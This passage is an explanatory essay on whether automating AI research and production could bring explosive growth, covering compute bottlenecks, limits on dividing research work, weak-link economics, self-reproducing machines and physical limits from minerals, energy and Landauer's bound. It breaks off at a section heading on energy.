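AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Whether a shortage of it would stop an acceleration depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more thinking can replace experiments. In the standard formula with equal weights on both inputs, multiplying research labour by a million while computing power stays fixed raises effective research input about 250,000-fold if σ is 2. If σ is 1/2, the same increase only doubles it, and adding more labour cannot raise it beyond that.

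Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for a software explosion at different values of σ. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, as Forethought assumes, the returns are reduced by labour's share in research, for which Forethought's median assumption is one half. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

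σ measures how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other. One estimate uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and computing power per employee rose. A larger rise for a given change in relative prices implies a higher σ. The data give an estimate of 2.58, which would mean that computing power is not a serious bottleneck.

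But as models grow, a useful experiment may also need more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu count the experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its best models, the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data are too limited to show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly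 wrong as a result.

The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that AI systems might learn more from each experiment. A laboratory that can predict how a large model will behave from tests a thousandth of its size can run a thousand times as many useful tests with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu treat this multiplier as fixed. If it rose as AI researchers became more capable, software progress would relieve the shortage of experiments. Eth and Davidson similarly argue that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. This is true for experiments on models of a given capability, but it doesn't help if researchers always need to test models as large as the newest ones.

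AI researchers expect a bottleneck, though not a complete one. In interviews that Forethought cites, they thought progress would be 40% slower with a tenth of the computing power. Five researchers estimated the effect of replacing each human colleague with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This would multiply research labour by 900, but on average they expected AI progress to become only about five times as fast.

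Under a strict bottleneck with a fixed supply of experiments, software would keep improving without a ceiling but ever more slowly, as knowledge does with a fixed number of researchers. If the limiting resource is computing power in general, and its supply grows at a constant rate n, software settles into exponential growth at the rate λn/β. Unlike the knife-edge case, this holds for a wide range of λ and β, because AI labour is plentiful and the pace depends on how fast the scarce input grows.

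The time needed to train each successor also slows the loop. Forethought models a laboratory that uses one extra doubling of software efficiency to halve its training time whenever the pace of software progress doubles. If the pace would otherwise double after every five doublings of software efficiency, it now doubles after every six. Progress still accelerates, but more slowly, and the simulated results hardly change, though training time cannot keep halving forever.

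### Dividing up the work

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that adding researchers cannot speed up progress beyond some limit. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory within ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Setting λ below 1 does not impose such a limit. It means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress, but enough researchers could still achieve any pace.

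Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds another input, *parallelization technology*. This is anything that lets people or AI systems divide research into separate tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is an example. If R is the number of researchers available and P is the number who can usefully work at once with this technology, effective research input is the smaller of R and P.

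What follows from automation depends on how fast P grows:

- If P keeps up with R, the usual condition on r applies.
- If P grows more slowly than R but faster than the technological frontier, growth still explodes, but later.
- If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making it accelerate forever.

Automated research can produce steady exponential growth at any r above 1. Suppose P doubles every year and there are more AI researchers than P can support. P then has the same role as a workforce that doubles every year, and technology settles into 1.2 doublings a year if r is 1.2, or 1.5 if r is 1.5. A higher r raises the growth rate but does not make growth explosive. If the human research workforce had been doubling every five years before automation, steady growth would become five times as fast and then stay at that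 rate. With r below 1 and a fixed stock of chips, researchers would eventually become the scarcer input again, and growth would slow.

This example assumes that P grows exponentially, which also needs justification. Improving the organisation of research is a research problem, and AI systems could work on it. P's growth might speed up as those systems improve or slow down as the easy gains run out. Trammell's model offers a plausible route to steady exponential growth, but it doesn't establish that AI will follow it.

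The limit itself is easier to defend. Some of the calculations in training a model must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one. Trying every possible model at once is impossible. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, a structure the size of the observable universe built from today's storage devices could not hold all the possible models.

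Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work. AI copies can do this more easily because they can start with the same knowledge and share their results immediately, so Trammell expects that automation could bring a large one-time jump in P. But copies also tend to share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

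Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. Limits on dividing up work apply to the number of researchers, but AI systems may also get better at choosing what to investigate. Past growth gives little indication of how tight these limits would be, because researchers have usually been scarcer than the means of coordinating them. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time. The results would show how many agents can work on a problem before extra ones mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

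### Whether the growth assumptions are justified

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He doubts that growth could keep accelerating for long enough, and argues that such an extraordinary claim needs stronger evidence than a period of rapid growth. In 1960, for example, researchers fitted world population to a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2026. But growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

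Thorstad first argues that ideas get harder to find, whoever looks for them, and cites the eighteenfold fall in research productivity behind Moore's law. This does not by itself rule out an explosion, because the condition on r compares that fall with the improvement researchers achieved. For Moore's law, β is about 0.2, which corresponds to an r of 5 if researchers do not duplicate one another's work. If better chips had supplied their own researchers at that rate, progress would have accelerated sharply. Thorstad also argues that chips are approaching physical limits, which is a better reason to doubt that such high returns will last.

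Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine tenths of an algorithm's running time can be eliminated and the rest cannot, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. The argument is decisive if the remaining tenth is permanent. If AI keeps reducing it, the maximum speed-up rises to a hundredfold when 1% remains and a thousandfold when 0.1% remains. Tadepalli's capability condition specifies how fast the remainder has to shrink. The central estimate suggests that it is shrinking fast enough, but the lower end of the range suggests that it may not be.

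Thorstad also observes that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and other measures of performance, and invites opponents to name a measure that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon is one such measure. But whether performance looks linear or exponential depends on the scale, as the earlier comparison of Elo points with odds showed. The condition on r avoids much of this problem because it concerns how much research AI systems can do and does not require a general scale of intelligence.

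Thorstad's most persuasive objection is that evidence from one period cannot support a claim about growth over many orders of magnitude. Chalmers had argued that small differences between designers can lead to large differences in what they design, and gave the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He similarly criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which mentions specific ways to improve an early AI system, such as training it on a larger library. Such improvements are plausible, but nothing shows that they would continue long enough to produce an explosion.

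Estimates of r are much better evidence than a single anecdote because they use years of data on inputs and results, but they still cover a limited range. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A prediction that software will improve a millionfold or more after automation goes far beyond that record, and even Forethought assumes that returns will get worse along the way.

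## What limits production: scarce tasks and machines that build machines

Faster research raises output only if the rest of production can use it. An economy also needs materials, machines, and work such as rewiring a building or looking after a patient. If one of these stays scarce, output can have a ceiling even when AI can do unlimited amounts of everything else. But if machines and AI systems can do all the work of building more of both, output can grow exponentially even without new ideas.

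### Unlimited abilities and limited output

Economists call a task a *weak link* if production needs it and doing more of other tasks cannot make up for it. In a common example, the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber seals brittle, and better engines would not have prevented the explosion.

In the standard formula, output Y depends on the amount Y_i of each task i:

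Y = (Σ α_i Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight α_i gives the importance of each task. The elasticity of substitution σ, which earlier measured how easily researchers could replace experiments, here measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is one half, the formula becomes much simpler:

1/Y = Σ α_i/Y_i

If AI makes one task unlimited, its term falls to zero. The other terms stay where they are, so output remains finite.

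The size of the gain depends on the task's share of income, s. In a competitive economy this share equals α_iY/Y_i, so the task's term in the sum is s/Y. Removing that term leaves (1 − s)/Y, and output rises from Y to Y/(1 − s). Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. If tasks that account for half of all income became free, output would double. The same arithmetic applies to Thorstad's example of the algorithm, where eliminating nine tenths of the running time makes it ten times faster.

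For other values of σ below 1, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)):

| Income share of the tasks that become free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

If σ is 1 or more, output becomes infinite once any one task can be done in unlimited quantity. So σ matters as much as the number of tasks AI can do. Charles Jones favours a low value in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation from the published essay, in which replacing all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, raises output by only 19%. This matches the table's figure for σ = 0.2.

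The history of computers supports a value below 1. If other tasks were easy to replace with computing, cheaper computing would have attracted a growing share of spending. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the share of US business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously.

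The figures in the table are for an economy where the people and machines that used to do the newly free tasks sit idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, the exponent would rise from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ). Making half the economy free would then quadruple output at σ = 0.5 and raise it 2.4-fold at σ = 0.2. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) similarly argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Moving workers would raise the ceiling on output without removing it, and the need to retrain them would make the real gain smaller.

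### Automation since 1950

In practice, the set of automated tasks keeps growing. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) models this process. Each time machines take over a task, the same number of workers can concentrate on fewer tasks, so the remaining human tasks limit production less. If machines take over a constant fraction of those tasks every year, output grows exponentially at a steady rate.

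Jones and Tonetti apply a richer version of this model to US data. To measure automation, they asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Around 1.7% of the remaining human tasks passed to machines each year. With σ set at 0.3, this raises the effective productivity of labour by about 2.4% a year, enough to account for all of its measured growth.

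They also find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the US would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving at the same pace. Better machines for the old tasks would soon have added almost nothing, because the tasks still done by people would have limited production.

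The 87% figure is fragile, falling to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rising to an implausible 134% if σ is 0.5. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, the lower bound on the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave that February, put automation's share of past growth at around half. They label their March draft preliminary.

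### Two simulated futures

The second half of their paper simulates what happens if automation continues. Research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in production and research. The extra output pays for more research.

In one simulation, machines continue to improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have historically. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%. In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. In a May 2026 talk, Jones presented revised simulations in which growth was slightly faster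 in the first case and considerably faster in the second.

Most of the gains from automation come late. At σ = 0.3, each halving of the share of tasks that people do makes labour about 2.7 times as productive, so going from 2% of tasks to 1% raises productivity by the same factor as going from 80% to 40%. When machines take over the last human task, output no longer depends on labour and becomes proportional to the stock of machines. Because research keeps making those machines better, growth in the model then accelerates without limit.

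If people must always do some tasks, machines eventually become so abundant that only those tasks limit output, and growth falls to the rate at which people get better at them. Jones and Tonetti assume that rate is 0.5% a year. If people did not improve at all, output per person would have a ceiling.

In an intermediate case, people always have something to do, but their share of tasks shrinks towards zero. Growth then depends on Φ, which measures how strongly the whole loop reinforces itself. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is the population growth rate. This formula has the same form as the earlier one for automated research on a growing stock of chips. In the first simulation, Φ is 0.95, so growth settles at 19% a year if the population grows by 1% a year. The economy approaches that rate very slowly. With Φ at 0.90, the final rate would be 9%. In the computer-industry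 simulation, Φ is 2.06, which is above 1, so growth is singular.

The data used to set up the first simulation cannot show which of these cases applies. Growth follows almost the same path in all three for 75 years.

### Whether the past can set the pace

Both simulations take the speed of automation from history, and critics doubt that history is a good guide to AI. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) points out that each new idea in the model improves machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, but companies would have strong reasons to direct research at whatever task was holding up production. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and it keeps the returns to research fixed even though AI might change them.

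Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", whose numbers grow with investment in AI. This would make less difference than it seems to, because an AI system that does a task already counts as a machine in the model. The results would change if these workers could improve, or spread to new tasks, faster than past machines did. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

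The blogger Bayesian Investor focuses on that speed. Past machines each did one kind of job, so automation advanced task by task and left many difficult tasks to people. A robot that can learn any job would take over much of that remaining work at once. Bayesian Investor expects such robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest case Jones now presents. The blogger argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and expects later limits to be inputs such as energy. In the formula, though, σ determines how much any scarce input holds back output, including energy.

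Jones answers such forecasts with examples of slow adoption. The computing power available on an ordinary desk has grown about 100-million-fold since the early 1970s, yet US growth has stayed near 2%. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 race that showed they could work. These examples are good evidence that one new technology rarely transforms a whole economy quickly, but weaker evidence about systems that can do every job, because no past technology could do that.

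If AI exceeds human ability at everything, the only human tasks left are those where customers want or laws require a person. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, mention childcare, sport and religious services as possible examples. Such services could limit the growth of consumption if people want them in fixed proportion to other goods. But factories do not need them, and Trammell and Korinek show that the stock of machines can keep growing exponentially even while scarce labour holds back the production of consumer goods.

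### Growth without new ideas

The simplest model of self-reproducing machines has one equation. Let K be the stock of machines, including the robots and computers that replace workers. Each machine can build m new machines a year, owners devote a fraction s of this capacity to building machines, and a fraction w of the stock wears out:

dK/dt = smK − wK

The stock grows exponentially at the rate sm − w. If m is 0.8, w is 0.1 and all capacity goes into new machines, the growth rate is 0.7 a year and the stock doubles in just under a year. If half the capacity goes into consumer goods, the rate falls to 0.3 and doubling takes 2.3 years.

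Today's economy cannot grow like this because each additional machine needs a worker to operate it, and factories cannot make workers. Binder estimates that people consume about four fifths of output and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Once robots can do the work, the shortage of workers no longer makes extra machines less useful.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. The effect of automating research alone is less certain. With the returns to research that Bloom and colleagues estimate for the whole economy, it would raise the long-run growth rate by only half. Robots that can do all human work may not need to be cheap at first, because they eventually become profitable if wages keep rising while the cost of a robot stays the same.

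If technology also improves, m rises and growth is super-exponential. If m grows by a constant percentage each year, the stock of machines follows a double exponential, which stays finite at every date.

### How the growth rate follows from production methods

The value of m depends on what each industry needs from the others. Suppose an economy has only a machine factory and a steelworks:

- Building one machine a year takes 0.75 machines in the factory and 2 tonnes of steel.
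- Making one tonne of steel a year takes 0.25 machines in the steelworks.

Building one machine a year therefore takes 0.75 machines in the factory and 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 in the steelworks, or 1.25 in total. A stock of K machines can build K/1.25 = 0.8K new ones a year, so m is 0.8. A tenth of the machines wear out each year, so the growth rate is again 0.7. To sustain this rate, the economy must keep 60% of its machines in the factory and 40% in the steelworks.

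Weak links matter here too, but they limit the rate of growth. Even if the factory needed no machines, each new machine would still tie up 0.5 machines in the steelworks. Improving the factory alone therefore can't raise the growth rate above 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 a year, at which the stock doubles every 4.4 months.

The same method works for hundreds of industries. If x lists the output of each industry, the condition for all of them to grow together at the rate g is

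x = Mx + Wx + gBx

Here M gives the goods each industry uses up, W the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and B the equipment it needs for each unit of yearly output. John von Neumann showed how to use such coefficients to find the highest possible growth rate and the mix of industries that achieves it.

Damon Binder's 2026 study *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this method to 398 industries, using US government data from 2017. It assumes that AI and robots do all the work but that production methods otherwise stay the same. Each row of the table adds a complication to those above it:

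| Assumption added | Doubling time at today's operating hours | Doubling time with plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Industry must pay for robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need twice as much equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Equipment and buildings take time to install | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

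The main case assumes that robots cost $30,000 each. If both their price and the computing they need are ten times higher, the doubling time at today's hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. Data from other rich countries, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom because their figures are unreliable, give doubling times of one to two years before robot costs are included.

The US economy could not grow this fast immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. Machinery is about 1% of output today but would be 17% in the fastest-growing mix. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how quickly industry could shift to that mix while maintaining current living standards. At today's operating hours, energy output takes about four years to double for the first time and about two years to double again.

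The study's calculation is more conservative than its results suggest. It doesn't let industries replace a scarce input with a plentiful one, so shortages of steel or machine tools already slow growth. Its weak point is the assumption that AI and robots can do every job in the loop, including maintenance and repairs. If they couldn't, the jobs that still needed people would eventually limit growth, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. The results describe physical output. Economic output as usually measured could grow more slowly, because machine-made goods would become very cheap.

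In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) reach a similar starting point with a simpler calculation. A year's output from US manufacturing is worth about half of the sector's physical capital, which suggests the capital could reproduce itself in about two years. They think better management by AI would reduce this to a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar then account for falling costs. Judging by other industries, they expect the cost of a robot to halve after every one to five doublings of production, and each halving of the cost doubles the growth rate. If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, a billionfold increase in robots, or 30 doublings, would take six years rather than 30. By the end, the number of robots would be doubling every 17 hours. They use animals as a guide to the fastest plausible rate and note that rats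 can double their numbers in about six weeks. If the doubling time for robots can't fall below that, the billionfold increase would take nearly eight years.

### How land, minerals and energy would end this phase

Machines can build more machines, but they cannot make more land. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which output depends on technology T, machines K and a fixed amount of land N:

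Y = T K^a N^(1−a)

The exponent a is the machines' share of income once they do all the work. If technology improves at the rate g_T and machines grow as fast as output, output grows at the rate g = g_T + ag, so g = g_T/(1 − a). If land earns 5% of income, a is 0.95 and output grows 20 times as fast as technology. Before automation, when machines earn about a third of income, the factor is 1.5. Technology that improves by 1% a year would support growth of 20% a year instead of 1.5%.

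Without new technology, growth in this model slows towards zero and output has a ceiling, though the ceiling can be extremely high. If machines start with the earlier values of 0.8 for m and 0.1 for w, all capacity goes into new machines, and land earns 5% of income, the stock of machines grows about 10^18-fold before growth stops.

That result depends on how easily machines can replace land. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. If the elasticity is one half, the weak-link formula applies instead, and making everything except land unlimited raises output only 20-fold. Trammell and Korinek think such a hard limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future, because natural resources earn less than 5% of income and that share has not noticeably risen. But the share reflects how scarce resources are today, and is much weaker evidence of how easily an economy a thousand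 times larger could do without them.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that iron and aluminium are plentiful enough for any growth it considers, but that copper is more of a problem. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines would require mining about as much again. Ore mined today averages about 0.5% copper, down from 2% in 1900. If the economy grew tenfold, miners would have to use ore with about 0.15% copper. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

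Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, though the parts must be larger, so the shortage need not stop growth. The study estimates that more expensive minerals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings. But a tenfold increase is just 3.3 doublings, and the study warns that its copper estimates probably become unreliable at that point.

Oil would run short sooner, because building enough to make the economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. Switching to solar power with batteries would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years, and switching to nuclear power would lengthen it to 1.4 years. These figures assume that plants run day and night, and they don't account for construction delays or consumption.

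Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to set the final limit on production on Earth, since producing much more energy than the planet receives from the Sun would make it too hot to live on. People now use less than a five-thousandth of the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight. If the economy doubled every year and energy efficiency didn't improve, its energy use would match incoming sunlight in a little over 12 years. After that, physical output on Earth could grow only as fast as energy efficiency improved.

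## How far software, chips and energy could still improve

Effective compute is the product of energy use, chip efficiency and software efficiency, so the orders of magnitude left to gain in each add up to the total distance to a ceiling. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that about 12 orders of magnitude remain for software, 6 for chip technology and 5 for energy on Earth, plus 9 more if solar panels in space captured everything the sun emits. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, its recent pace, it would gain all 32 orders of magnitude in 32 years. Forethought presents these figures as a rough research note, and some are much firmer than others.

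### Software, compared with a human lifetime of learning

The software estimate compares training an AI system with educating a person. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in 30 years, or 10^9 seconds. Forethought extended the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and assumed that GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations to train. If each of those operations were as useful as one in the brain, the system would need 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn the same things. Software could then become five orders of magnitude more efficient before it matched human learning.

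In its later study of a software intelligence explosion, Forethought assumed that training the first system able to automate AI research would take 10^28 operations. That is four orders of magnitude more than the figure for the brain, but Forethought widened the gap to a range of two to six because both figures are uncertain.

The comparison is crude in other ways too. A language model learns hundreds of professions at once and a person usually learns one, so the figures understate the model's efficiency. But a baby's brain starts with a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce, and the 10^24 operations do not include that process.

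Human learning is unlikely to be the best possible, and the same study lists seven ways to improve on it:

| Possible gain over human learning | Guessed factor |
|---|---|
| Training on far more data | 10 to 100,000 |
| Spending all the time on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of the variation between people | 3 to 10 |
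| Better basic learning algorithms | 3 to 30 |
| Sharing thoughts directly instead of through language | 3 to 10 |

The low estimates multiply to about 10^4 and the high estimates to about 10^14. Forethought considered 10^14 extremely high and suspected that some gains overlapped, so it lowered the top figure to 10^10. Adding these 4 to 10 orders of magnitude to a gap of 2 to 6 gives the study's range of 6 to 16. Adding them to a fixed gap of 5 gives 9 to 15, and the midpoint is the 12 in the headline estimate.

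If the upper end for gains beyond the brain were 12 orders of magnitude, the range would be 9 to 17 and the midpoint 13. This probably explains why Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives 13 orders of magnitude for software in its summary but 12 in the body. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the guesses.

The gain from more data is the largest guess and also the easiest to check. A scaling law for language models suggests that, for a given amount of computation, the best results come from training on about 20 pieces of text per parameter. The brain has around 10^14 synapses, which play a similar role to parameters. If it takes in one data point a second, it receives only 10^9 in 30 years, about two million times fewer than this rule calls for. Applying the scaling law in full gives a possible saving of 4.5 orders of magnitude.

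Taken literally, this means about 3 × 10^19 operations would be enough to train a system equal to a person. That is only three times the largest compute budget that *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) used for its small test models, which were graded on fairly easy questions. The scaling law almost certainly doesn't apply to brains this directly, and counting one data point per second is arbitrary.

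Forethought partly avoids this problem by asking how much more a fixed amount of computing power could achieve, rather than how little computing power could do the same job. Savings in computing power must run out, since no software could make a pocket calculator think like a top expert. Gains in what a fixed amount can achieve may have more room to grow, but they are harder to measure, and most of the evidence on software efficiency is about savings.

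The measured savings are small compared with the guesses. Patel and Han found that between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, a combined factor of 44, or 1.6 orders of magnitude. Tests on small models may understate progress, because some algorithms bring large gains only at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10^20 operations but fourfold in a run of 10^25. Even so, the 700-fold saving at the level of GPT-2 is just under three orders of magnitude, which is less than Forethought's lowest guess for gains beyond the brain. Forethought acknowledges that the lack of precedent is a reason for scepticism.

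### What the training figures from 2026 change

Both assumptions about training compute now look too high. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise on tasks. A reply to that post points out that "most" does not rule out larger flagship models.

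The trend behind the 10^29 figure broke in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of initial training to continue the pattern of hundredfold jumps, but it used less than the model before it. A run of that size would have occupied at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips for months, and researchers had found ways to improve performance with less compute.

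If a system that can automate AI research takes only 10^26 operations to train, the gap to human learning is two orders of magnitude. Keeping the guess of 4 to 10 beyond the brain gives:

| Operations needed for training | Gap to human learning | Total room for software | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 | 5 | 9 to 15 | 12 |
| 10^28 | 4 | 8 to 14 | 11 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 6 to 12 | 9 |

With the wider uncertainty in Forethought's later study, the range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude becomes 4 to 14, again with a midpoint of 9. Using 10^26 operations instead of 10^29 therefore removes two or three orders of magnitude, because AI companies have already made part of the improvement that the estimates treated as still to come. It also makes the estimate less secure, because only two of the nine orders of magnitude now come from a comparison with something that exists, the human brain, down from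 five of twelve.

The first system to automate research fully might still need more than 10^26 operations, since people were still choosing many of the research problems in 2026. Larger training runs could also make up for some of the lost room for software improvement. A company that fully automated research with 10^26 operations, but had the chips for 10^28, could make its next run a hundred times larger, which would raise effective compute as much as a hundredfold gain in software efficiency.

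Training efficiency also misses some kinds of software progress. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two predicted text almost equally well after initial training, but they scored 130 and 140 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Kaplan explains such gaps by saying that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without improving its text prediction. Part of that gain comes from extra computing power, so it is unclear how much of it to add to the software estimate.

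### Chips and Landauer's limit

The chip estimate rests on firmer ground, because physics sets a minimum price for erasing information. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. A colder chip would need less energy per bit, but on Earth the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the chip saved.

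Forethought turns this into a limit on calculation by counting the bits an operation erases. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit result erases at least 8 bits, and intermediate steps erase a few more. Rounding to ten bits gives at most 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips in 2025 performed about 10^13, which leaves room for improvement by a factor of three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

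The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is well-established physics, but the number of bits erased per operation is a rough assumption. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, allow for between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches per operation. If each operation had to erase 3,000 bits, the limit would be 10^17 operations per joule, only four orders of magnitude above the 2025 level.

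A calculation described by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, goes to the other extreme. It treats a *token*, the piece of text a language model produces at each step, as 12 bits and applies Landauer's limit to those bits alone. Today's chips use roughly 50 quintillion times that minimum, which would leave room for energy efficiency to improve by nearly 20 orders of magnitude. But the calculation leaves out the billions of operations needed to choose the token, so it is relevant only if chips could do nearly all of that work without erasing information.

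Present chip designs will stop improving much sooner. Ho and colleagues modelled the energy that CMOS chips, the standard kind, lose when switching transistors and charging the wires between them. They estimate a 50% chance that improvement will end before chips become 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, with a plausible range of 50 to 1,000 times. Forethought's figure of two orders of magnitude for the current paradigm comes from this work. The other four and a half orders of magnitude require a different kind of chip, and no one has shown how to manufacture one. Ho and colleagues calculate that even CMOS chips, at their limit, could perform about 10^35 operations with a year of the world's energy supply, a billion times Kaplan's figure of 10^26.

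*Reversible computing* could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit, which applies only when a computer destroys information. An ordinary adder replaces 3 and 5 with 8, and nothing in the result shows which numbers produced it. A reversible adder would keep the 3 along with the 8, so that the machine could recover the 5. Such leftovers soon fill the memory, and erasing them would use the energy that the method was supposed to save. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that the machine can avoid this by copying out its answer, then running the whole calculation backwards until the leftovers are gone.

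This roughly doubles the number of steps and needs extra memory. Reversible circuits save energy mainly by running slowly. In typical designs, a circuit that runs at a tenth of the speed loses about a tenth as much energy per operation, but a company would need ten times as many chips to do the same work in the same time. Reversible computing would therefore replace a limit set by energy with one set partly by the supply of chips.

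### Energy on Earth and from the sun

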